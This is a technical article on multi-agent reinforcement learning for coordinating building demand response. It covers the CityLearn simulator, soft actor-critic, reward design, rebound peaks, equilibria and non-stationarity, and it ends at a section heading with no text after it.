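# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for coordinated demand response: independent learners and centralised training

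## Demand response and the learning algorithms applied to it

Demand response means changing when customers use electricity, or how much they use, in response to a price, a request or a target from the grid. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so the few hours of highest demand determine how many power plants and cables a region needs. Moving load out of those hours can cost less than building the capacity to serve it. Buildings make up about 70% of electricity demand in the United States, according to *CityLearn* (Vázquez-Canteli, Dey and colleagues, 2020), which cites an estimate that demand response could cut peaks by roughly 7% to 27%, depending on the region.

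A single house is too small to matter to a grid operator, but a few hundred can matter if their batteries and heat pumps are coordinated. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is one way to coordinate them. Each building gets its own controller, or agent, which learns by trial and error (usually in simulation) how to run the building's equipment. The agents affect one another through the district load, which is the sum of all the buildings' net electricity use in each hour. Researchers disagree about whether the agents can learn separately or need to share information during training, and their experiments have given conflicting results.

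### The evening peak and what a building can move

On 29 July 2025, from 7 to 9 p.m., California's large power companies used the batteries in more than 100,000 homes, which had signed up in advance, to feed the grid. Demand typically peaks in that window, as people come home from work and turn on appliances, according to Semafor's *California is pushing the limits of crowdsourced energy*. PG&E's *Power to the People* explains that solar output also falls as the sun sets, so other sources, such as gas plants, have to ramp up. PG&E put the batteries' contribution at 535 megawatts; pv magazine's *California's home batteries are replacing gas plants and saving hundreds of millions* (2025) gives an average of 539 megawatts, about 1.9% of the state's peak demand. The event changed when the households drew power from the grid but hardly changed how much electricity they used, since each battery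 had to charge at another hour.

A battery is the simplest load to shift because it can charge at noon and run the house at 7 p.m. A hot-water tank can heat up in the afternoon and supply the evening's showers, and some buildings have a tank of chilled water that does the same for air conditioning. The heat pump can also cool or warm the rooms before the expensive hours, but then the building itself stores the heat or cold, and the occupants feel the difference. An electric car is a large battery that is away for part of the day. Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues (2024), in *CityLearn v2*, class lighting, cooking and entertainment as non-shiftable.

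The usefulness of each storage device depends on the household. In one home that Nweye and colleagues simulated, hot water made up only 7% of the load and nobody drew any in 330 of 407 hours, so the tank rarely discharged its full capacity. Shifting load can also create a new peak, called a rebound peak, if every battery in a district charges in the same cheap hour.

### How to score a district

The net electricity use of building $i$ in hour $t$, $e_t^i$, is what it draws from the grid minus what it exports. The district load is the sum over all buildings, $L_t=\sum_i e_t^i$. Suppose ten homes have a combined load of 20, 30, 50 and 40 kilowatt-hours in the four hours starting at 5 p.m. If their batteries shift 10 kilowatt-hours of load from the third hour to the first and 5 from the fourth to the second, the load becomes 30, 35, 40 and 35, ignoring losses.

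| Measure | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (kWh) | $\max_t L_t$ | 50 | 40 |
| Ramping (kWh) | $\sum_t \max(0,\,L_t-L_{t-1})$ | 30 | 10 |
| One minus load factor | $1-\text{mean}(L)/\max(L)$ | 0.30 | 0.125 |

Ramping matters because power plants have to follow increases in demand, but its definition has changed. Vázquez-Canteli and colleagues added up every hourly change, upward or downward, while Nweye and colleagues count only the increases. Ramping in the example falls from 40 to 15 under the older definition and from 30 to 10 under the newer one, so ramping scores from the two versions of the simulator are not directly comparable.

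A building's energy cost is its imports in each hour times that hour's price, summed over all hours, $\sum_t \max(e_t^i,0)\,p_t$. Under this formula, the household earns nothing for exports. Lowering cost can raise peak demand, because a low price at 2 a.m. stays low even if every building moves its consumption to that hour.

Comfort is usually measured as the share of hours in which the indoor temperature is outside a band around the thermostat setting. Some studies also measure how far outside the band it is, in degree-hours. There is a trade-off between comfort and electricity savings. Nweye and colleagues trained a controller for one home's cooling and found that making the penalty for over-cooling twelve times heavier cut electricity use by 12% but almost doubled discomfort, from about 202 to 400 degree-hours.

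The last measure is tracking, which applies when a district has promised to follow a target load. Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy (2026), in *Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts*, use two error figures for it. The normalised mean bias error is the average of $L_t$ minus the target, as a percentage of the average target. The root-mean-square error is normalised in the same way. Both are needed because hours above the target can cancel hours below it in the bias, so a low bias alone is little evidence that a district followed its target closely. Against a flat target of 35 kilowatt-hours, the bias in the example is exactly zero before and after the batteries act, while the root-mean-square error drops from 32% to 10%.

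Researchers often divide such scores by those of a rule-based controller that follows a fixed timetable, so a score of 0.88 means 12% better than that controller. In the CityLearn Challenge 2020, a competition for learning controllers, the winning team averaged 0.879. Two of the four finalists scored above 1, which is worse than the rule-based controller.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Every hour, an agent controlling a battery receives an observation consisting of the time, the price, the weather and the battery's charge. The full state of the system also includes things the agent may not see, such as the charge in a neighbour's battery. The agent then picks an action, such as charging at 40% of capacity, and receives a reward, a number that the designer defines to reflect the goal. The policy, written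 $\pi$, is the rule that turns observations into actions.

The agent's aim is not the next reward but the discounted return,

$$G_t = r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. For storage this number is no detail. A battery that charges at noon pays off at 7 p.m., seven steps later. With $\gamma=0.99$ the later reward keeps 93% of its weight; with $\gamma=0.9$ it keeps 48%, and charging may no longer look worthwhile.

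To choose well, the agent needs an estimate of what each action leads to. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. Q-learning, the classic method, estimates the value of the best policy by correcting a running guess after each step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

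Here $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, which includes a reward the agent has received.

The update does not depend on who chose the action or when, which makes the method off-policy. An agent can therefore store its past steps in a replay buffer and learn from each of them many times.

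The $\max$ in the formula is hard to compute for batteries and heat pumps because their actions are continuous, and a computer cannot list every charging rate between $-1$ and $1$. Actor-critic methods avoid this problem by using two neural networks. The critic estimates $Q$, and the actor, which is the policy, learns to output actions with high estimated $Q$. Only the actor is needed after training.

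### Soft actor-critic

Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced soft actor-critic (SAC) in 2018. Its objective adds to the expected return a bonus for randomness:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid o_t))\big)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid o))=-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(a\mid o)\big]$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy, which measures how spread out its actions are for a given observation $o$. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. The agent keeps trying different charging rates when $\alpha$ is high and settles on whichever looks best as $\alpha$ approaches zero. The bonus keeps the agent from settling too early on a schedule that happened to work in the first simulated week.

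SAC trains two critics, $Q_{\phi_1}$ and $Q_{\phi_2}$. For each step that it samples from the replay buffer, it draws a fresh next action $a'$ from the current policy and computes a target:

$$y=r+\gamma\Big(\min_{j=1,2}Q_{\bar\phi_j}(o',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid o')\Big)$$

Both critics then move towards $y$ by reducing the squared error $(Q_{\phi_j}(o,a)-y)^2$. The bars mark slowly updated copies of the critics, which keep the target from changing as quickly as the critics do. The minimum is there because an actor trained against a single critic would learn to choose actions that the critic overrates, whereas two critics seldom overrate the same action by the same amount. The actor maximises $\min_j Q_{\phi_j}(o,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid o)$. Some descriptions in the building literature are simpler; Mohammadi and colleagues, for example, write the method with one critic per building.

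Choosing $\alpha$ by hand is awkward, because its effect depends on the size of the rewards. A penalty on the load of 25 homes is many times larger than a penalty on one home's, and a temperature that suits the one will drown out the other's reward or vanish beside it. In a later paper Haarnoja and colleagues let the algorithm adjust $\alpha$ itself, by minimising

$$J(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\alpha\,(\log\pi(a\mid o)+\bar{\mathcal{H}})\big]$$

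where $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ is a target entropy. When the policy is less random than the target, $\alpha$ rises; when it is more random, $\alpha$ falls. A common default for $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ is minus the number of actions. For a lone battery that gives $-1$, the entropy of a uniform choice over about a fifth of the range from full discharge to full charge.

SAC is popular for controlling batteries and heat pumps because it handles continuous actions directly and reuses data. A table-based method would have to divide the actions into discrete levels, and ten levels for each of three devices already make 1,000 combinations per home. A simulated year at hourly steps holds only 8,760 decisions per building. As an off-policy method, SAC can learn from each of them repeatedly, while proximal policy optimisation, its main alternative, discards experience after a few updates. Off-policy learning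 also lets SAC begin with data generated by a rule-based controller, an option that CityLearn includes. Reusing data is a problem when the neighbours are learning too, because old experience dates from a time when they behaved differently.

Nweye and colleagues found that SAC cut energy cost by up to 6.7% more than rules did over 17 simulated days. However, a rule tuned to reduce the peak of a two-home district did 2.6% better than SAC on the average daily peak. The SAC reward in that test was electricity consumption, not the district's peak.

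### Many agents and three ways to train them

When several buildings learn at once, the problem is a partially observable Markov game. It consists of $N$ agents, a shared state $s$, a set of actions for each agent, and a rule $P(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$ for how the state changes after all agents act. Each agent $i$ receives its own observation $o_i$ and reward $R_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$, and tries to maximise its own discounted return. If all the rewards are identical, the game is fully cooperative and is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

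The designer's choice of reward largely determines which of these a district is. In Mohammadi and colleagues' study, every building receives the same reward, a penalty for the district's tracking error plus the average discomfort, so the problem is a Dec-POMDP. A designer can instead reward each building only for its own consumption. If prices are also fixed in advance, no building's action affects another's return, and the game splits into $N$ separate problems, none of which takes the district peak into account. One of CityLearn's built-in rewards lies between these two. It multiplies a building's squared net load by the district's net load, so drawing power is penalised more when the district as a whole is importing.

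The simplest training arrangement to describe is the fully central one, in which a single agent sees the observations of all buildings, sets every device and receives one reward. In a district of 25 homes with a battery and a heat pump each, this agent must choose 50 numbers every hour. It also needs live data from every home for as long as it runs.

In the fully decentralised arrangement, each building has an independent learner that treats the other agents as part of its environment. The standard example is independent SAC, which has one SAC learner per building and no shared critic. It is easy to extend to more homes, but each agent's environment keeps changing as the other agents change. Agents described as independent can still need district-wide data during training. Mohammadi and colleagues' independent SAC agents act on local observations and a broadcast target, but they learn from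 a shared district reward, which requires adding up the district load.

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) uses shared information only during training. Typically, a centralised critic takes the observations or actions of all agents as input while they learn. After training, each agent acts on its own observations, without the critic. The best-known CTDE method is MADDPG, which gives each agent a critic that takes all agents' actions as input. A common alternative is MAPPO, the multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation with a centralised critic.

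The simulators' terminology differs slightly from this. *Agents*, a page of CityLearn's documentation by the Intelligent Environments Lab, distinguishes centralised, independent and "coordinated" control. Coordinated agents share information with one another and may continue to do so in operation, which CTDE rules out.

### CityLearn

Most experiments that compare these arrangements run in CityLearn, an open-source simulator of building districts first released in 2019. In each simulated hour, the controller receives observations from every building and returns actions. The simulator then updates the energy storage and loads, sums the district load and returns rewards. CityLearn supports a single central agent or one agent per building, as well as rule-based controllers and model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a plan using a model of the system and carries out its first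 step.

An agent can use more than 50 observations, including the calendar, the weather and price with forecasts 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead, the carbon intensity of the grid, and the building's own loads, temperatures and states of charge. Storage actions range from $-1$ to $1$, where negative values discharge and positive values charge a share of capacity, and heat-pump actions range from 0 to 1 as a share of full power. Nweye and colleagues caution that some of these observations are hard to obtain in a real house because live solar irradiance data is usually behind a paywall and few homes measure their own heating load.

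In the first version, agents controlled only storage. The simulator read each building's heating and cooling needs from files its developers had computed beforehand, assuming that no action changes the indoor temperature. A backup controller overrode any action that would have left the building short, and it reduced any release of chilled water that exceeded what the rooms required. This design made the simulator fast and simple, but it also ruled out discomfort, so a controller could not trade comfort for a lower peak as a real one might.

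Version 2, whose journal paper Nweye and colleagues published in 2025, removes that assumption. A recurrent neural network, trained on detailed building simulations, predicts the indoor temperature from the heating or cooling supplied, the weather, the number of occupants and the temperatures of previous hours. An agent can now set the heat pump's power and let the indoor temperature drift, making occupants less comfortable, and simulated occupants can override the thermostat. Version 2 also adds electric cars, power outages and access to more than 900,000 synthetic models of US buildings. The project's current page, LF Energy's *CityLearn*, still describes a backup controller that keeps occupants comfortable whatever the agents decide, which is accurate for agents that control storage but not for those that control the heat pump.

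Results can vary a great deal between CityLearn districts, so a result from one is weak evidence about another. Nweye and colleagues trained independent agents with the same reward in three neighbourhoods where each home had a battery, solar panels and a hot-water tank. Average daily peaks fell by 8% in the Californian neighbourhood (73 homes) and by 42% in the Texan one (100 homes). In the Vermont neighbourhood (43 homes, in winter), the agents did not learn to shift load at all.

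The developers recommend the simulator for quick comparisons between controllers rather than for absolute figures in dollars or kilowatt-hours. Its heat pumps follow an idealised efficiency formula, and the developers say the simulator still needs validation in real districts. It also has no model of the grid, so outside a simulated outage a building can draw any amount of power and cables never overload. The homes in a CityLearn district are linked only through the sum $L_t$ and whatever reward the designer derives from it.

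## How a shared grid makes one building's best choice depend on the others

The cost of supplying a district rises faster than its load. Operators run the cheapest power plants first and turn to more expensive ones as demand grows. Losses in a cable rise with the square of the current, and a transformer that often runs above its rating wears out early. An extra kilowatt-hour therefore costs more when the neighbours are also using a lot of power, so one building's best plan depends on theirs. If cost rose in proportion to load, each building could plan alone, and their separate best plans would add up to the best plan for the district.

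A simple way to model this is to set the district's cost in each hour to the square of its load, $C(L)=L^2$. For two buildings that draw $e^1$ and $e^2$ in the same hour,

$$(e^1+e^2)^2=(e^1)^2+(e^2)^2+2e^1e^2$$

The first two terms are what each building would cost on its own. The last term couples the two buildings' costs, and it is zero if either building draws nothing. The cost of charging a battery at noon therefore depends on whether the neighbours also charge at noon, so a building needs some idea of when they will charge to work out its own best hour.

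### A charging game for two homes

Suppose two homes must each draw 3 kW for one hour, and each can choose hour A or hour B. The district cost is the sum of the squared hourly loads, $L_A^2+L_B^2$.

| District cost | Home 2 picks A | Home 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Home 1 picks A | 36 | 18 |
| Home 1 picks B | 18 | 36 |

Each home's best choice is whichever hour the other doesn't use. If both choose by coin flip, they pick the same hour half the time, and the expected cost is 27, which is 50% above the lowest possible cost.

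Random choice does much better in a bigger group. Suppose $N$ homes flip coins, with $N$ even, and let $K$ be the number that land on A. $K$ has mean $N/2$ and variance $N/4$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]=9\,\mathbb{E}\big[K^2+(N-K)^2\big]=9\Big(\frac{N^2}{2}+2\cdot\frac{N}{4}\Big)=\frac{9N^2}{2}\Big(1+\frac{1}{N}\Big)$$

An even split costs $9N^2/2$, and the expected excess over this from independent choices is $1/N$, or 50% for two homes and 1% for a hundred. If all the homes follow one signal into the same hour, the cost is $9N^2$, twice the minimum however many homes there are. A hundred homes that ignore one another do almost as well as a hundred that coordinate perfectly, provided their choices are independent.

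When homes choose their hour at random, the peak's relative excess over an even split shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, more slowly than that of the squared cost. A hundred homes that split evenly draw 150 kW in each hour. If each home flips a coin instead, the busier hour averages about 162 kW, and if all follow the same signal, it reaches 300 kW.

Electric cars can raise the peak load on a shared grid when they all respond to the same price. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews 44 studies of price-responsive charging, one of which simulated ten American feeders, the cables that serve a neighbourhood. The residential feeder's peak rose by 20% when every car began charging as soon as the cheap period started, but fell by 5% when the cars started at random times.

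### Incentive failure and learning failure

Suppose electricity costs the two homes 1 per kilowatt-hour in hour A and 2 in hour B, regardless of demand. Each home pays 3 if it picks A and 6 if it picks B, whatever the other does. Both therefore pick A, which creates a minimal example of the rebound peak, with a district cost of 36.

Each home has found the action that maximises its own reward, but the district is worse off as a result, so this is an incentive failure. A better learning algorithm would only make it worse. The district's cost rises from 27 with half-trained agents that still choose at random to 36 with fully trained ones.

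A learning failure occurs when the rewards are aligned but the agents do not find a good joint plan. Suppose both homes receive the negative of the district cost as their reward. If both start in hour A and each moves to the hour that was empty the day before, they switch between A and B together, and the cost is 36 every day. Choosing at random does not fully solve the problem if both homes pick A with the same probability $p$. The expected cost is then $18+18\,(p^2+(1-p)^2)$, which is at least 27 for every $p$. The homes can only reach an expected cost of 18 if they behave differently.

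A poorly designed reward and a failure in training can both put the district's peak load at the wrong hour, so the load curve alone is a poor guide to the cause. It is more useful to check whether the designer's intended plan would have earned the agents more reward. If it would not have, the reward needs changing. Otherwise the problem lies in the training, and a centralised critic may help because it accounts for how the other agents' actions affect each agent's return during training. Even a perfect critic cannot correct a poor incentive, because a home facing a fixed price will still choose the cheap hour.

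### Rebound peaks in the field

The best evidence for rebound peaks comes from a randomised experiment with people rather than learning controllers. In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024) divided 202 electric cars in Alberta into three groups. Owners in the first group earned 3.5 Canadian cents for each kilowatt-hour they charged at home during off-peak hours (the eight hours from 10 p.m. and the four hours from 10 a.m.), which cut the variable price by about 19%. Owners in the second group earned the same rate for all home charging but let software decide when to charge. The third group was a control.

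Too few cars in the area share a transformer, so the researchers assigned them in groups of ten to "virtual" transformers with capacities between 12 and 24 kW and added up how far each group exceeded those limits. Among the owners with off-peak rewards, overloads fell by about 70% in peak hours but rose by 133% in off-peak hours, and average maximum demand per transformer was 24% above the control group's. The software staggered charging in the second group, whose maximum demand was 17% below the control group's.

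More cars left the software-managed group (20 of 70) than the off-peak group (9 of 70), partly because of a password fault. Bailey and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming the departed cars behaved like control cars, and the results barely changed. Drivers on a real shared transformer may also keep more similar hours than ten scattered volunteers, so the experiment could understate the overloads.

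*Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) reaches a similar result by taking charging sessions from a pilot and delaying them until midnight, when the cheap rate begins. The new spikes were sharper than the peaks without any incentive, and sometimes larger. Five of the six field studies in Hirth's review, including the Alberta experiment, found a new peak. The exception was a trial at public chargers in Utrecht, where transformer congestion fell by 21%. The operator paid a network charge that rose with the load on the local transformer, and it capped charging in the low-price periods.

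### A price that rises with the load

The obvious repair is to make the price follow demand. Set the price in each hour equal to the load $L$, so that a home using $x$ pays $xL$. The bills then add up to $L^2$, exactly the district's cost. When the home considers using a little more, it weighs

$$\frac{\partial (xL)}{\partial x}=L+x,\qquad\text{whereas the district's marginal cost is}\qquad \frac{dL^2}{dL}=2L$$

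The difference, $L-x$, is what the home's extra use adds to its neighbours' bills. It is zero when one home makes up the whole district. In a district of 100 equal homes, each home pays only about half the cost that its extra use adds.

In the two-home game, each home pays 18 if they share an hour and 9 if they split, so both want to split even though a home that moves gets only half of the saving. Now suppose both homes prefer hour A, and moving to B is a nuisance worth 12. A home that moves cuts its bill from 18 to 9 but ends up 3 worse off, so it stays. Its move would have saved the district 18 on supply, more than the nuisance of 12, but the other 9 of the saving would have gone to the neighbour.

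Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, give a fuller example. Two consumers each want to run a 5 kW appliance for ten hours from the same starting time, and the price doubles from \$5 to \$10 per kilowatt-hour when they overlap. Each hour of delay costs a consumer \$30 in inconvenience. If both start when they like, each pays \$500. If one waits ten hours, each pays \$250 for electricity and the one that waits also bears \$300 in inconvenience, so the total cost falls from \$1,000 to \$800. Neither volunteers to wait, because waiting would raise its own cost from \$500 to \$550. In their larger simulation of self-interested reinforcement learners, the highest cost with six consumers was more than double the highest cost under central scheduling, although learning failures may account for part of that gap.

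A price equal to $L$ is a case of hourly proportional billing, which splits each hour's cost among consumers in proportion to their use. *Demand Side Management in the Smart Grid* (2017) proves that this scheme has a stable outcome if the price per unit rises with load, that the stable outcome is unique under further conditions, and that it is generally not the best outcome for society. For quadratic costs, the paper also bounds the price of anarchy, the ratio of the cost of the worst stable outcome to the lowest possible cost.

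The uniqueness result applies to loads that consumers can divide between hours. If each of the two homes can charge at 1.5 kW in both hours, doing so is the only stable plan under a price of $L$. It costs the district 18, and the homes don't need to agree on who goes first. Many batteries can charge this way, but a washing machine cannot split its load, and a car charging at full power does not.

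Charging $2L$ instead of $L$ would give the right incentive. In the example with the nuisance of 12, a home that moved would save 18 on its bill, the same amount the district saves. But the bills would total twice the cost of supply, and someone would have to decide what to do with the surplus.

Wholesale electricity prices already work somewhat like this, since they reflect the cost of the last power plant needed. Hirth's main point is that most simulations leave this out. Of the 38 studies he reviewed, 34 fix prices before the cars respond. He simulated 100 German households, half with a car that optimises its charging against hourly prices and can sell power back. With fixed 2025 prices, the neighbourhood's peak draw from the grid rose by 260%, even after he adjusted for the extra electricity the cars use. When he let the national price rise with national demand, the peak rose by 5%. Charging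 raised prices in the cheapest hours until the whole night was about equally cheap, so the cars charged more slowly over more hours.

This is a strong argument against taking the largest simulated rebound peaks at face value, but it depends on cars being spread evenly over the country. If only a quarter of local grids have that many cars, the peak rises by 78%, and for a single grid the rise is back at 260%. One district's demand hardly affects the national price, which does not include the cost of overloading a local transformer. A fixed price and the rebound peak it causes are therefore realistic for a pilot of a few dozen buildings, which is what most simulated districts represent. Hirth also solves for the market outcome directly, with perfect foresight within each month, so the result does not show that separate learners would reach it.

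Prices also limit herding in a local market. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,200 Belgian households with solar panels and batteries that trade with each other every 15 minutes. One household that charged around midday and discharged in the evening gained about €1.13 a day. As more households copied it, the midday price rose and the evening price fell, and the gain turned negative at about 210 to 240 households.

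The learners only partly reached this balance. When each household had its own neural network, some learned to trade between midday and evening. When all the households shared one network trained with proximal policy optimisation, none did, although a single household could have profited by starting. The shared network therefore failed even by the standard of each household's own profit, much like the two identical controllers that could not act differently from each other.

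### Individual, shared and mixed rewards

In a simulated district, the designer does not have to charge anyone a real price and can choose any reward function. Most reward designs fall into one of three groups.

| Design | Example of a reward for building $i$ | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $-p_t\,e_t^i$ | Incentive failure, if the price leaves out costs to others |
| Shared | $-L_t^2$, the same for every building | Learning failure, because one building's effect is hard to see |
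| Mixed | $-(1-\beta)\,p_t\,e_t^i-\beta L_t^2$, with $0<\beta<1$ | Some of each, depending on $\beta$ |

The weight $\beta$ does not have to be large. In the two-home game with fixed prices of 1 and 2, a home whose neighbour has picked A pays 3 more to move to B and saves the district 18. It moves if $18\beta>3(1-\beta)$, that is, if $\beta>1/7$. The threshold depends on the units of the two terms and on the number of homes, so a weight that works in one district may not work in another.

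Individual rewards can work when the price carries enough information about the load. *Demand-Side Scheduling Based on Deep Actor-Critic Learning for Smart Grids* (Lee, Wang and Niyato, 2020) simulated 32 households that each minimised their own bill, with a small bonus for completing chores, while the price rose with the ratio of peak to average demand. The agents learned to spread the morning peak over the afternoon, but reduced the evening peak less.

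Vazquez-Canteli, Detjeen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for adaptive demand response in smart cities*, gave ten buildings in Austin a price that rose linearly with their total demand. Agents that learned only from their own data did as well as agents that also saw the other buildings' states. A hand-tuned rule did better than both. The buildings were very similar and their chilled-water tanks could store cold in any amount, so there may have been little left to coordinate.

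Individual rewards work badly when a gain appears only if many agents change together. In another of Pan and colleagues' markets, generators sell reserve capacity. One generator that raised its price alone gained at most £0.08 million a day, while all 66 together would have gained £9.05 million. Independent learners earned only £0.56 million to £3.69 million more than honest bidding. This was good for customers, who would have paid for the larger gain. But a district that could save money only through joint action would face the same problem, because each building's reward would barely change if it acted alone.

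A shared reward reflects the joint gain, but it is a noisier signal for each building. When 100 homes split evenly, one home's 3 kW accounts for about 2% of the district cost, so changes in what the other 99 do can easily hide its effect. One remedy is to reward each building for its own marginal contribution to the district's result.

Mixed designs are common. The tracking penalty in Mohammadi and colleagues' study is fully shared. In *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation*, Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026) instead kept their agents self-interested but added system-wide measures, such as grid congestion, to the observations and rewards. They argue that price signals alone can synchronise loads and make prices volatile.

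Direct comparisons have not settled whether individual or joint rewards work better. Atrazhev (2023), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Energy Coordination in Demand Response Methods*, trained four algorithms to run the batteries in the CityLearn Challenge 2022 district, once with individual rewards and once with joint rewards. IPPO (proximal policy optimisation with separate critics) and IA2C (a simpler actor-critic method) learn independently, while MAPPO and MAA2C are their counterparts with a centralised critic. The table gives the average daily peak relative to the same district without batteries, so lower is better.

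| Controller | Individual reward | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| IA2C | 1.47 | 2.36 |
| IPPO | 2.07 | 2.53 |
| MAA2C | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| MAPPO | 1.61 | 1.53 |

Joint rewards hurt both independent learners badly and helped only MAPPO. That fits the idea that a learner without a centralised critic struggles to work out its own effect on a shared reward. However, every controller in the table made the peak worse than having no batteries. Random actions scored 1.76, and Atrazhev's tuned rule scored 1.02. His reward formula already adds the district's saving to the building's own, and it replaces any negative total with zero, so a slightly harmful action and a very harmful one earn the same. Atrazhev suspects the reward is the problem. Because all the methods failed, their ranking is weak evidence of which design would suit agents that worked.

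### Nash equilibrium and potential games

The stable outcomes in these examples are Nash equilibria. Write $\pi_i$ for agent $i$'s policy, $\pi_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $V_i$ for agent $i$'s expected return. A joint policy $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by changing alone:

$$V_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*)\;\ge\;V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i$$

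An equilibrium need not be good, even with a shared reward. If the reward in the two-home game is minus the district cost, there are three equilibria: home 1 in hour A and home 2 in hour B, the reverse, and both homes choosing by coin flip. When home 2 flips a coin, home 1 has an expected cost of 27 in either hour, so it cannot improve by changing only its own choice.

Repeating the game adds equilibria. Perera and colleagues analysed a repeated game in which sharing the preferred hour costs each consumer 1, having it alone costs nothing, and moving away while the other stays costs $1+p$. Taking turns is an equilibrium if $p$ is smaller than the discount factor, but the players may not reach it. They ran 1,000 simulations with $p=0.5$ in which more successful strategies spread through a population. With a discount factor of 0.51, most runs ended with everyone using the preferred hour. With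 0.95, a larger share ended in turn-taking.

Independent learners have the best theoretical support in potential games. In these games a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy tracks every agent's private gains:

$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

An agent that improves its own return also raises $\Phi$, so the agents climb the same hill without knowing it. Any game with a fully shared reward is a potential game, with the shared return as $\Phi$. The game with a price equal to load is one too. For a single round, its potential is minus

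$$\sum_h \tfrac12\Big(L_h^2+\sum_i (x_h^i)^2\Big)$$

plus any inconvenience, where $x_h^i$ is what home $i$ uses in hour $h$. Differentiating the bracketed cost by $x_h^i$ gives $L_h+x_h^i$, the quantity each home weighs. The top of this hill is not where the district wants to be. In the example with the nuisance of 12, the potential puts a cost of 27 on crowding into hour A and 30 on splitting, while the district's own costs are 36 and 30.

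*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that agents separately following the natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that measures each step by how much it changes the policy, all converge to a Nash equilibrium if the steps are small enough. In *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) show that the agents come within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium, meaning that none could gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing only its own policy, after a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon$. In the best earlier result, the number was proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$.

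These theorems concern convergence to an equilibrium, which may not be a good one. With a fixed price, the two homes also play a potential game, and they converge to the rebound peak. The condition on step size also matters, because two homes that both move to the hour that was empty yesterday never settle, even though their game has a potential. *Analysis and Implementation of a Hourly Billing Mechanism for Demand Response Management* (Jacquot, Beaude and colleagues, 2017) proves convergence for consumers who switch to their best plan one after another, and bounds how long it takes.

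Building controllers also break several of the theorems' assumptions. Sun and colleagues assume that an oracle gives each agent the exact value of its actions against the others' current policies. A SAC agent must estimate those values from a replay buffer recorded while the others followed older policies. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) works with exact gradients, finite action sets and policies that observe the full state, whereas a battery controller chooses from a continuous range of actions and observes mostly its own home. A district can also stop being a potential game when the buildings observe the district load, because one building's change then affects what the others do later.

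SAC's entropy bonus changes the game itself. In the two-home game with the shared reward, a SAC agent facing a neighbour who picks A with probability $q$ would pick A with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(18(2q-1)/\alpha\big)}$$

While the temperature $\alpha$ is above 9, the only equilibrium is $p=q=\tfrac12$, so each home chooses between its two options with equal probability and the district pays 27.

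## Non-stationarity: learning while the other buildings learn

Even where a good equilibrium exists, independent learners have to find it while their neighbours are also learning. Each home estimates the value of using electricity in a given hour from its past rewards. Those rewards depended on what the neighbours were doing at the time, and the neighbours may behave differently by the next update.

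### What one building experiences

Let $k$ count training updates, and let $\pi_j^k$ be agent $j$'s policy after $k$ of them. Agent $i$ controls only its own action $a_i$, so the transition it experiences is the true one, averaged over what the other agents currently do:

$$P_i^{k}(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\Big(\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^{k}(a_j\mid o_j)\Big)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents, and for continuous actions an integral replaces the sum. The rule $P$ on the right never changes, so the left side depends on $k$ only because the other agents' policies do. Averaging the reward $R_i$ in the same way gives $R_i^k(s,a_i)$, which also depends on $k$. The dependence of these two quantities on $k$ is called non-stationarity.

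If the neighbours stop learning, $k$ drops out and agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent problem. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that this holds even if the neighbours act at random, as long as the probabilities of their actions stay the same. While they are learning, an agent's return can change even if its own behaviour does not, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally. In the two-home game with a shared reward, a home that always charges in hour A earns $-36$ while its neighbour does the same and $-18$ once the neighbour has moved to another hour.

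In a CityLearn district, a home's neighbours can affect only its reward and any observation that includes the district load. If each home has a fixed tariff and a reward based only on its own bill, nothing that affects its return changes with $k$, and all the homes learn to use power in the cheap hour. Designers introduce shared rewards and load-dependent prices to prevent this clustering, and these make each home's learning problem non-stationary.

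### Why the convergence proof stops working

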